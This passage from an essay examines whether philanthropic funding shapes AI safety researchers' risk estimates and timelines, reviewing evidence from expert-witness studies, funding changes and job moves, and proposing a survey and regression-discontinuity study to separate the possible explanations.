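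Those results apply more naturally to AI companies, whose researchers assess the dangers of products the companies sell. A sponsorship effect like the one in drug trials would lower these researchers' risk estimates, which would widen the gap between them and grantees even if donors had no influence. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found no such difference between industry and academia, but its industry group included people at any company.

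Many grantees also have no obvious number to aim for. An expert witness for the prosecution knows that a high score helps the prosecution. A grantee usually gets money to study how models work or to train newcomers, and may never have to give the donor a probability. Bensinger's 2021 survey suggests that grantees weren't simply copying the funder.

A grantee would still know which answers to avoid. It would be awkward to be paid to reduce the risk of extinction from AI while putting that risk at 0.01%, even if nobody at the foundation complained. This pressure would remove very low estimates without pushing anyone towards very high ones. Nobody at the 2026 summit gave a very low estimate, which is consistent with this idea but equally consistent with self-selection.

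### Why the results may still apply

Central banks, like foundations, don't sell anything, and they have good reasons to want to know whether their policies work. If the gap that Fabo and colleagues found is real, an institution with no profit motive can still influence research because it has committed itself to a view. A foundation that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk has made a similar commitment. It has less control over what its grantees publish than a central bank's managers have over what their staff publish, but it decides whether to renew the grants.

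Grantees who need their funding renewed have a much larger stake than the forensic experts had. Some depend on one donor for their whole income, year after year. In the American experiment, a day's pay and a short talk were enough to change professional judgements. But none of these experiments varied the amount of money, so they can't show whether a bigger stake produces a bigger bias. Experts may become loyal as soon as they have a side, and further fees may not make them more loyal.

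Grantees also benefit when other people think the risk is large. If governments and donors all came to believe it was 0.1%, the field would probably shrink and many people would have to find other work. Safety researchers at AI companies share this interest, so comparing grantees with them would not detect its effect. But one person's answer to an anonymous survey has almost no influence on the field's budget, so this interest gives any individual little reason to exaggerate. It would matter more if colleagues came to admire people who warned about the risk and to distrust people who played it down.

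AI risk estimates also leave a lot of room for judgement. The forensic experts' scores shifted more on the test that required more judgement, and even that test has a manual with fixed scoring rules. No such manual exists for estimating the probability of human extinction, so the same loyalty could shift an AI researcher's estimate further.

The forensic experts, however, had never heard of the offenders before that day and had no opinion to defend, whereas many AI safety researchers settled on a risk estimate years ago. The sceptics who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk barely changed their minds, and funding may have as little effect on long-held estimates as arguments do. If so, a funding effect should be largest among newcomers, who are still forming their views when they get their first grant.

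### A rough idea of the size

The forensic results can be roughly converted into changes in AI risk estimates. If the prosecution and the defence each moved their experts' scores by the same amount in opposite directions, working for one side changed scores by at most about 0.43 standard deviations in the American experiment. In the earlier invented example, researchers' log-odds of existential risk had a standard deviation of 1.75. With that spread, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations would raise an estimate of 5% to about 10%, and the smaller gap in the German experiment would raise it to about 7%.

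In log-odds, those shifts are about 40% and 20% of the distance from 5% to the safety leaders' median of 25%. They may underestimate a funder's effect on AI researchers, because grantees depend on their funder for much longer than a day. They are perhaps more likely to overestimate it, because donors rarely tell grantees which answer they want and researchers tend to look for funding effects where they already suspect them. The larger figure also comes from the file on which the two sides differed most. If effects of this size applied to AI researchers, a donor's influence could double a small risk estimate, but most of the gap would still have to come from selection, persuasion from other sources and better knowledge.

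## Researchers who disagree with their funder, and changes of funding

Experiments on expert witnesses can't show whether donors have influenced AI safety researchers. Some critics of the funding network think the influence is obvious, while its defenders point to grantees who openly disagree with their donors. People who lost or changed their funding may provide better evidence, because one can compare the same person's estimates before and after the change.

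### The charge that donors manufacture concern

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on AI risk to a small circle of donors and calls the resulting movement "top down". As evidence of the donors' influence, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

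The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to show what donors did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. Sacks has since left the White House and launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pentagon officials took up the attack in September 2026, but Forlini (2026) observes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seems to have grown during their campaign.

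The commentator Kevin Bass makes a stronger argument, because he describes a mechanism. In a post on X, Bass (2026) points out that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares, which he values at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures funds groups that warn about AI and groups that test AI models. Bass argues that if Anthropic prospers, both kinds of group have more to spend, and the warnings create demand for the testing. He concludes that the alarm will grow "independent of objective facts".

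Such a loop could exist, but it would mainly affect how many warnings the public hears. A richer donor can pay for more articles by people who were already worried without changing their beliefs. The timing also gives little support to the claim that the loop changes researchers' beliefs, because safety leaders' median risk estimate in 2026 was no higher than safety researchers' in 2021, when Anthropic was only a few months old.

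An older reply to such charges, in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), is that a nonprofit looking for easy money would hardly choose an obscure subject and study it for years. That defends the field's founders well, since the field had very little money when they started, but it doesn't defend someone who joined in 2026, when philanthropists expected to give AI safety about $1.85 billion.

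### Grantees who disagree

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy answered a milder version of the charge a year before Sacks made his. He wrote in a forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), that his organisation had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about its basic premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He added that grantees often disagree with one another and sometimes push for nearly opposite policies. He linked to an example of a grantee who doubts the risk but gave no list, so outsiders can't check the count.

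One such grantee is the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Before changing its name in November 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a project he leads to build a test of how well AI can do AI research. In June 2026, his newsletter with Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". The large grant evidently did not stop him from publicly rejecting one of the donor's main premises.

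But a Princeton professor can afford to disagree, and a test of AI's research ability is useful whatever one expects it to show. A young researcher whose rent depends on the next grant would be a much better test of pressure. (Disagreement can also go the other way. In 2021 MIRI's researchers gave far higher risk estimates than the staff of the funder that paid for most of its work.)

Criticising the donor may be riskier than disagreeing about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy seems happy to work with its critics. His "honest best guess" was that this is much less true of Good Ventures, and that someone could lose a grant for publicly criticising it or Moskovitz. He thought that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024 came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, especially for his own team. According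 to Coefficient Giving, the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, which should make Good Ventures' opinion of a grantee matter a little less.

Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said other donors had money for it. Good Ventures was selecting on politics, and grantees could learn from this to avoid some subjects, whatever probability of extinction they give.

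Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving the organization partly because philanthropy comes with "particular power dynamics". Although he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, people could easily think he was. His account suggests that people treat a possible funder differently, but he doesn't describe anyone changing an estimate because of it.

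### Paying for sceptical arguments

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. One winner put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' goals, below 1%. Another argued that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Schukraft writes that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

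Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Schukraft calls the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. This grant is better evidence than the essay prizes of whether researchers will disagree with their funder, because the institute will want another grant after three years, while the essayists had nothing more to lose once they had won. Even so, the institute reported in 2024 that eight weeks of argument had barely changed the sceptics' views.

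A contest can also spread a donor's interests while rewarding people who disagree with the donor's conclusions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists prize competitions among four ways in which the field develops and spreads its ideas, along with online community-building, forecasting and research papers. A sceptic who spends a month on a contest essay about deceptive alignment is still working on the donor's question. Funding could therefore change what people study without changing their risk estimates, and a survey of those estimates would not detect this effect.

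### Hundreds out of how many?

One clear dissenter is enough to refute the claim that every grantee must share the donor's views, but even hundreds can't refute a claim about the average effect of funding. Suppose a donor's grants raise the estimates of 500 grantees by 10 percentage points and have no effect on another 500. The average effect is 5 points, even though the donor could point to 500 grantees whom its money never influenced.

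The dissenters' estimates may have changed too. A sceptic who says 2% might have said 1% without the grant.

"Hundreds" also means little without the total number of people funded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 42% of machine learning authors put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Suppose Open Philanthropy had funded 300 people who would say the same. They would make up 43% of the total if it had funded 700 people, about the same share as in the survey, but only 10% if it had funded 3,000.

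Muehlhauser gave no total, and any total would depend on whether it included, for example, the thousands of people who have taken BlueDot Impact's courses. The hundreds he mentioned may also include people who think the donor isn't worried enough. If sceptics turned out to be rare among grantees, self-selection could explain it.

### When FTX's money disappeared

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and some AI safety researchers lost money they were counting on. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with their opinions about AI, so the case avoids the problem of a donor dropping people whose views have changed. If dependence on FTX had raised their risk estimates or shortened their timelines, we would expect that effect to fade somewhat after the bankruptcy.

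But a grantee who replaced the FTX money with a grant from Open Philanthropy would still have depended on a donor worried about AI. A useful comparison would separate these grantees from those who left the network altogether, and would need estimates from shortly before the bankruptcy and about a year after it. Neither Bensinger's 2021 survey nor the published results of the 2026 summit survey identify who had FTX money, and both surveys took place too far from the bankruptcy.

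Good Ventures later created a similar opportunity when it stopped funding some organisations. Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 that his team had helped direct other donors' money to some of them. Habryka thought, though he was unsure, that most projects Good Ventures wouldn't fund never found another donor. If some organisations found new money and others didn't, researchers could compare the two groups, provided the new donors hadn't chosen organisations for their views on AI.

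### Timelines fell for everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month FTX collapsed. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which machine learning authors expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. Comparing FTX grantees' timelines before and after the bankruptcy would therefore mix the effect of losing funding with the effect of seeing AI improve.

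The invented figures below show how misleading this could be.

| | 50% date in autumn 2022 | 50% date in autumn 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees who lost FTX money | 2040 | 2034 | 6 years earlier |
| Similar grantees who kept their funding | 2040 | 2032 | 8 years earlier |

Looking only at the first row, one might conclude that losing the money made people expect AI sooner, and so that FTX's support had been making their dates later. A comparison known as difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first:

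(2034 − 2040) − (2032 − 2040) = +2 years

Losing funding made researchers' forecast dates two years later, as we would expect if funding had been making them too early. This calculation assumes that both groups' forecasts would have changed by the same amount if neither group had lost funding.

Machine learning authors would be a poor comparison group because their timelines were much longer to begin with. In 2022 they expected HLMI in 2060, 38 years away, and in 2023 they expected it in 2047, 24 years away, so the expected wait fell by 37%. For a safety researcher who in 2022 expected human-level AI in 2035, 13 years away, the same proportional fall would leave a wait of about 8 years in 2023. The researcher's date would then be 2031, only four years earlier, while the authors' date moved 13 years earlier. Subtracting one change from the other would suggest that losing FTX's money had made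 the researcher's date nine years later, even if it had no effect. The comparison group should therefore consist of people whose timelines were similar before the funding was lost.

Risk estimates seem to have drifted less. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the question's wording. A before-and-after comparison without a second group would probably be less misleading for risk than for timelines, at least over those two years.

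### Researchers who changed employers

The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025. That month Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch, announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate ordinary work. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor".

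People who thought AI was very likely to kill everyone would be unlikely to start such a company, so the funding network had probably been supporting several people who disagreed with it. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, also said around that time that he was not very worried about violent AI takeover and that on balance he supported faster AI development. But the founders' change of job isn't enough to determine their estimates of AI risk or how those estimates changed. That would require each founder's answer to the same question while at Epoch and again some time after leaving. The founders also exchanged a grant-funded salary for a stake in a company that would profit from rapid automation, so any change could come from the new incentive as easily as from the end of the old one.

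Researchers have also left AI companies because they were worried about AI. Alexander mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after human-level AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, at the risk of losing about $2 million in shares, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Risking that much money is good evidence that he is sincere, but poor evidence of how his old salary or new funding affected his estimate, because his fear of AI was a reason he left.

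Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, may be a more useful case. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel is attacking the story that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work. But if Goertzel is right, Coxon stayed worried while large companies were paying him to build AI, which suggests a selection effect and is evidence against the idea that employers determine what people believe. Similarly, according to Alexander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before he had a job in technology.

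The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and gave a 10% to 50% chance that it would destroy humanity. His warnings don't necessarily show that leaving freed him to say what he thought. Rapid progress in AI could explain them, and could also explain why Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who had helped to invent the same technology, began warning about it publicly in the same year without leaving an employer. Alexander describes neither as affiliated with a major AI company, which is odd in Hinton's case, since he had only just left one.

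### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees are likely to donate too. Much of this wealth is in shares that are hard to sell until Anthropic lists on the stock market. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that in September 2026 the next wave of AI safety funding still depended on two AI companies listing. Such money could reach Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

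Estimates from before and after this change can't be compared until grantees receive the money. Even then, the timing will again make it hard to separate the effect of the funding from the effect of AI progress. Anthropic's shares will probably be worth most when AI is improving quickly, which is also when everyone's timelines are likely to shorten.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so money from its staff would not be entirely independent of the present donors. It could also pay for grantees to give louder warnings about AI, as Bass argues Good Ventures' Anthropic shares already do. Other critics worry that organisations meant to oversee Anthropic will be reluctant to criticise it if its staff fund them. A grantee could do both by giving a high estimate of the risk from AI in general and a low one for Anthropic's own models.

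## A study that could separate the explanations

Nobody recorded researchers' estimates in a way that would allow a comparison before FTX's money disappeared or before researchers left Epoch AI, and AI was improving during both periods. A study planned in advance could record estimates beforehand and account for AI progress. It would begin with an ordinary survey of the three groups to measure the gap, then add four components to find out what causes it.

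### Finding people and asking them questions

Public records would supply most of the names. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants online, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes a table of the total recommended for each organisation. Most of these entries are organisations, so the study team would have to collect staff names from the organisations' websites. The second group would be people who have published AI safety papers but have no grant from the funding network. The reference group would be a random sample of authors from the conferences that AI Impacts used.

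The records will misclassify some people, because not every grant is public and someone without a grant may work in an office that a donor pays for. Every respondent would therefore report any earlier support, such as a paid fellowship, and the share of last year's income that came from each source. The researchers could then compare people who get 5% of their income from the network with people who get all of it.

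Respondents would also give the year they first heard the arguments for AI risk and the estimate they held before entering the field. The earlier estimate is much less reliable than the year, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A grantee who moved from 5% to 25% may honestly recall starting at 20%, which would make self-selection look more important than it is. The study could check a few of these memories against old blog posts.

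All three groups would answer the same questions in the same month, and each respondent would be randomly assigned one of two forms of each question. For timelines, half would give years and half would give probabilities. For risk, half would give a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and half would divide 100% among several outcomes that include it. If the gap between the groups is similar in both forms, the wording probably didn't cause it.

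An indirect question about timelines would also be useful. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Extrapolating from that rate gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents estimated the date of HLMI directly. A grantee who wants to please a funder knows which way to adjust a direct estimate, but probably wouldn't think to adjust an answer about past progress.

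### How large the groups should be

A reasonable target is to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise an estimate of 5% to 9.5%, or one of 25% to 40%. That is close to the largest shift that the American experiment on forensic experts would suggest. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's log-odds and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, answers to the second question had a standard deviation of about 1.77. Setting s to 1.75 and d to ln 2 (0.69) gives 100 people per group.

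Adjusting for an earlier answer from the same people greatly reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for much of the variation between them. If the two answers have a correlation of r, that number is multiplied by (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible given how little people changed their minds in the persuasion experiments, 36 people per group would be enough.

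Detecting an effect half as large in log-odds, about what the German experiment would suggest, would take four times as many people, or 400 per group if participants haven't given an earlier answer. If opinions vary more widely than they did in 2021, with a standard deviation of 2.25, detecting even a doubling of the odds would take 165 per group.

The researchers would also have to decide before seeing the data how to handle very low estimates, for example by treating everything below 0.1% as 0.1%. An estimate of 0% has no log-odds, and one of 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2, which is so far from most answers that a few like it could change a group's mean.

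Larger groups would not remove the effect of selection, which is why the study needs the components below.

### Applicants just above and just below the line

Suppose a funder scores applications from 0 to 10 and funds everyone who gets at least 7. Applicants who score 9 probably differ in many ways from those who score 4, and may well be more worried about AI. But applicants at 7.1 and 6.9 should be almost the same, since a reviewer in a different mood could easily have swapped them. One gets the money and the other doesn't, more or less by luck. A study that uses this luck is called a regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

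later estimate = a + b × funded + c × score

where "funded" is 1 for people who got the grant and 0 for the rest. The c term allows for estimates that rise or fall steadily with the score. The b term is any sudden jump at the cut-off, and this jump is the funding effect. If log-odds a year later were −1.6 just below the line and −1.2 just above it, for example, the grant would have raised estimates from about 17% to 23%.

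Researchers have often used this design to study science grants. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied it to Dutch grants for people who had recently finished a PhD. The funder followed its scores strictly. Of the applicants just above the line, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. Chances differed little between other neighbouring ranks, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the jump. Part of the reason was that 59% of the narrow winners applied for the later grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers. If AI safety grants work the same way, winning one would make people more likely to seek money from donors a few years later, and so keep them under any pressure that comes with seeking it.

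In a study of AI risk, applicants would give their estimates before the funding decision and again a year later. The first estimates should not jump at the cut-off. If they do, the funder has been putting worried applicants just above it, and the comparison fails. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, similarly checked junior scientists who had applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics measured before the decision.

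The timing is practical because Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals began with a 300-word expression of interest, and a survey could have gone to each applicant as soon as theirs arrived. An independent team would have to run the survey and keep the answers from the funder. News about AI during the following year would reach both funded and unfunded applicants, which avoids the main difficulty with the FTX case.

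The result would apply only to borderline applicants. Researchers who barely got a grant may worry more about getting the next one than researchers whom every donor wants to fund, so the effect of pressure at the cut-off could be larger than its average effect on grantees.

Funders also depart from their scores. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) found that NIH directors sometimes funded applications out of score order. The design still works if crossing the line makes a grant much more likely. If it raises the chance of funding by 60 percentage points, analysts divide the jump in estimates by 0.6 to get the effect of funding. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, which concerns fellowships for young scientists, describes limitations of the method when a funder skips several strong applications for others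 that suit its priorities. A donor that passed over high-scoring sceptics would create this problem.

### Whether funders see enough applicants

A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised experiment because high scorers have grants and low scorers don't, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of the score. The number of people has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is now the correlation between having a high score and being funded. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives this factor as 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve around the cut-off and 4 if they are evenly spread.

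These factors are based on the assumption that estimates change linearly with the score. Analysts who don't trust that assumption use only the applicants close to the cut-off. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four earlier studies and found that this raises the factor to between 9 and 17.

The table applies these factors to the 72 people (two groups of 36) that a randomised experiment would need. Everyone has to answer both before and after the decision.

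| Design | People needed if the cut-off is strict | People needed if crossing it raises the chance of funding by 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of grants | 72 | 200 |
| Cut-off, all applicants, bell-curve scores | 198 | 550 |
| Cut-off, all applicants, evenly spread scores | 288 | 800 |
| Cut-off, only applicants near the line | 648–1,224 | 1,800–3,400 |

The last column matters even if the funder follows its scores perfectly. If 40% of the people just below the cutoff get other money from the network within the year, the share of people funded differs by only 60 percentage points between the two sides.

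Some programmes have enough applicants for the easier versions of this study. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports 878 applications in the year to March 2023, and 263 grants. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's alignment fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of places as roughly 120.

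If half the applicants replied to the first survey and 70% of those replied again, the Long-Term Future Fund would have supplied 307 people, the AISI fund 280 and MATS 770. These totals make programmes that accept few people look more useful than they are, because precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, and only about 42 of the MATS answers would come from fellows. The Long-Term Future Fund's funded and rejected groups were closer in size, and it would have had enough people for a strict cut-off with all applicants included. None of the three would have enough for a comparison limited to applicants near the cut-off if many rejected applicants found other funding. Pooling several rounds would help, and once a pilot has shown how scores are spread, free software such as *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026) can replace these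 rough factors.

MATS fellows also work closely with a mentor for months, so a jump in estimates at the program's admission cut-off would reflect the combined effects of funding, arguments and new colleagues. That would help someone who wants to know the network's effect, but not a donor who wants to know about pressure from its grants.

A lottery would require far fewer people. If a funder drew lots among the applications it found hardest to decide, the study would need answers from only 72 applicants, provided that those who lost the draw didn't get money from elsewhere in the network. Funders can identify such applications. *The grant decision boundary* gives nine fictionalised examples of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly accepted or rejected within six months, for amounts from $6,000 to $175,000. The donor would give up little by holding the lottery, since it would have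 funded some of these people anyway.

### Named and anonymous answers

To detect pressure, the researchers would randomly assign respondents to answer either anonymously or under their own names in a public table. Everyone would agree to accept either assignment before learning which one they had. Otherwise, nervous people would drop out of the named group only, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The people under the most pressure may refuse to take part at all, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of pressure.

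Comparing named grantees with anonymous grantees isn't enough, because names can affect answers for reasons unrelated to money, such as a fear of sounding like a crank. Safety researchers without network money have the same fear, so they show what names do when the donor has no hold on people. Suppose the answers came out like this:

| | Named | Anonymous | Change in odds when named |
|---|---|---|---|
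| Grantees | 25% | 20% | × 1.33 |
| Other safety researchers | 8% | 10% | × 0.78 |

Attaching names to the estimates raises grantees' odds by a third and lowers unfunded researchers' odds by about a fifth. If grantees worry as much as unfunded researchers do about sounding like cranks, funding has raised grantees' public odds by a factor of 1.33/0.78, or 1.7.

This comparison uses four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each cell. Truly anonymous answers also can't be linked to people's earlier answers, so the study couldn't use those to reduce the sample it needs. Detecting a doubling would take 200 people per cell, or 400 grantees and 400 other safety researchers. At the reply rates of the 2020 and 2021 surveys, getting answers from 400 grantees would require inviting about 700 to 1,050.

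### Telling people who paid

Half the grantees would learn on the first page that a donor from the network had paid for part of the survey. The other half would learn this on the last page, where they could withdraw their answers. The same people could take part in both this experiment and the one on names, because they would be assigned to groups independently in each. With 200 grantees in each half, the researchers could detect a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.6.

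The study would have to analyze each group separately. A grantee might raise an estimate on seeing the donor's name, while a professor who dislikes the donor might lower one in protest, and these changes would cancel out in the overall average. If everyone's estimates rose by the same amount, politeness towards the donor would be a better explanation than dependence on grants.

The sponsor's name can also affect who replies. To measure this, the researchers could name the donor in half the invitations to machine learning authors. At the 2023 survey's 15% reply rate, they would need to send about 1,330 invitations to get 200 answers, and that many invitations would be enough to detect a change of about 6 percentage points in the reply rate. Grantees' invitations would leave the donor out, so that any mention of the donor on the first page would still be new to them.

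### Questions that can be scored within a year

People who know more about AI should make more accurate forecasts about it. Each respondent would answer 10 questions, drawn at random from a large set, about events in the next 12 months. Some should be about how fast AI will improve, including at tasks where progress has been slow, such as robotic housework. Others should be about harm, such as how many serious incidents companies will report under New York's new AI law. A few should have nothing to do with AI, to show whether a group is good at forecasting in general. A prize for accuracy would give grantees a reason not to slant these answers.

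The number of questions matters more than the number of people, because all the researchers are scored on the same outcomes. Suppose grantees' average Brier score were 0.02 better than other researchers', and the difference varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10. Detecting that difference would take (2.8 × 0.10/0.02)², or 196 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 31. Both figures assume the questions are unrelated, so the set would have to cover many separate trends.

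With about 200 questions and 400 grantees, each question would get about 20 answers from grantees, enough for a rough average. The scores could show whether grantees expect too much progress, too much harm or neither.

### Obstacles

The cut-off component needs a funder's help, because only the funder has the scores. Coefficient Giving might agree, but it would be paying staff to help test whether its money distorts the field. Projects that its staff help to set up have no cut-off, so the design would work mainly for small grants to individuals. It would still cover newcomers, whose views are most likely to change.

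The Long-Term Future Fund, which had the best-balanced numbers, is shutting down. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund has moved almost all of its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. This helps applicants but hurts the study, because several other funders can now immediately see anyone whom one funder rejects.

Lightcone Commons has no single cut-off either. Each funder or evaluator ranks projects, and funders split the cost of those they agree on (Habryka, 2026), so an applicant can be above one funder's line and below another's. But the software can immediately show how grants would change if a funder had more or less money. Researchers could use it to calculate how much smaller the round would have had to be for each funded applicant to get nothing, or how much larger for each rejected applicant to get something. That amount could replace the score.

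Hurried reviewing may help the study, because the design needs luck to play a part in who ends up just above the funding line, and quick judgements increase that luck. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, though he spent longer.

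Studies of science funding often face the problem that rejected applicants find other donors. Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH research grant led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Papers by rejected applicants were as likely as those by successful ones to list at least one source of funding. The grants may have made little difference to anyone's work, or the rejected applicants may have found the money elsewhere. A null result for AI risk estimates would be just as ambiguous, so the second survey would have to ask everyone about their income again.

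Some rejected applicants will leave the field instead. In Wang and colleagues' study, near misses were 11.2 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to still be active at the NIH a year later. Among those who stayed, the near misses went on to write more highly cited papers than the narrow winners, which could mean that failure had taught them something or that the weaker scientists had left. If the least worried applicants leave AI safety after a rejection and ignore the second survey, those who remain will look as worried as the grantees, and the study will miss a real funding effect. The researchers should therefore keep track of applicants who take other jobs and pay everyone to answer the second survey.

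Because the field is small, an employer, a job title and a year of entry could identify many grantees to anyone who knows it, even with names removed. If respondents expect this, the anonymous half will adjust their answers too, and the study will underestimate the effect of pressure. A university outside the field could hold the data and publish only averages for groups of ten or more.

At $50 an answer, paying 1,000 people in the main survey and 300 applicants answering twice would cost a modest $80,000, plus staff. Finding a neutral sponsor would be harder. Even AISI's government-run alignment fund includes money from AI companies and philanthropists. A national science agency with no AI safety programme might be the most neutral choice. Failing that, a donor from the network and a critic of it could share the cost and agree on the questions, and the experiment on sponsorship would measure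 some of the sponsors' remaining influence.

### Deciding beforehand what the results would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish how they would interpret each possible result. Otherwise they could make almost any pattern fit the explanation they favour.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | First-time applicants are already about as worried as grantees | First-time applicants are close to the reference group |
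| Funder selection | Among similarly qualified applicants, those with higher first estimates get higher scores | First estimates and scores are unrelated |
| Persuasion | Estimates jump at the cut-off, even in anonymous answers, mostly among people new to the arguments | No jump, or an equal jump among people who had long known the arguments |
| Pressure | Names or the sponsor's name raise grantees' estimates more than other people's | Neither makes a difference |
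| Better knowledge | Grantees forecast AI more accurately, including slow progress and harm | Their forecasts are no better, or are better only when progress is fast |

The study also needs to define "no difference". With 200 people per cell, if the measured effect on the named and anonymous answers were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. The researchers could then rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a 50% increase. The test for funder selection is more sensitive, and with 300 applicants it could detect a correlation of about 0.16 between first estimates and scores.

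Four components and two outcomes (risk and timelines) make at least eight tests. If funding had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Each component should therefore have one main test, named in advance, and the researchers should treat the others as suggestions for later work.

Grantees' estimates could plausibly jump at the cut-off and be the same with and without names, which would still be hard to interpret. Good arguments might have persuaded the grantees, or they might have talked themselves into the donor's view. A third survey, a year or more after the grants ended, could help distinguish these explanations, because estimates should fall only in the second case.
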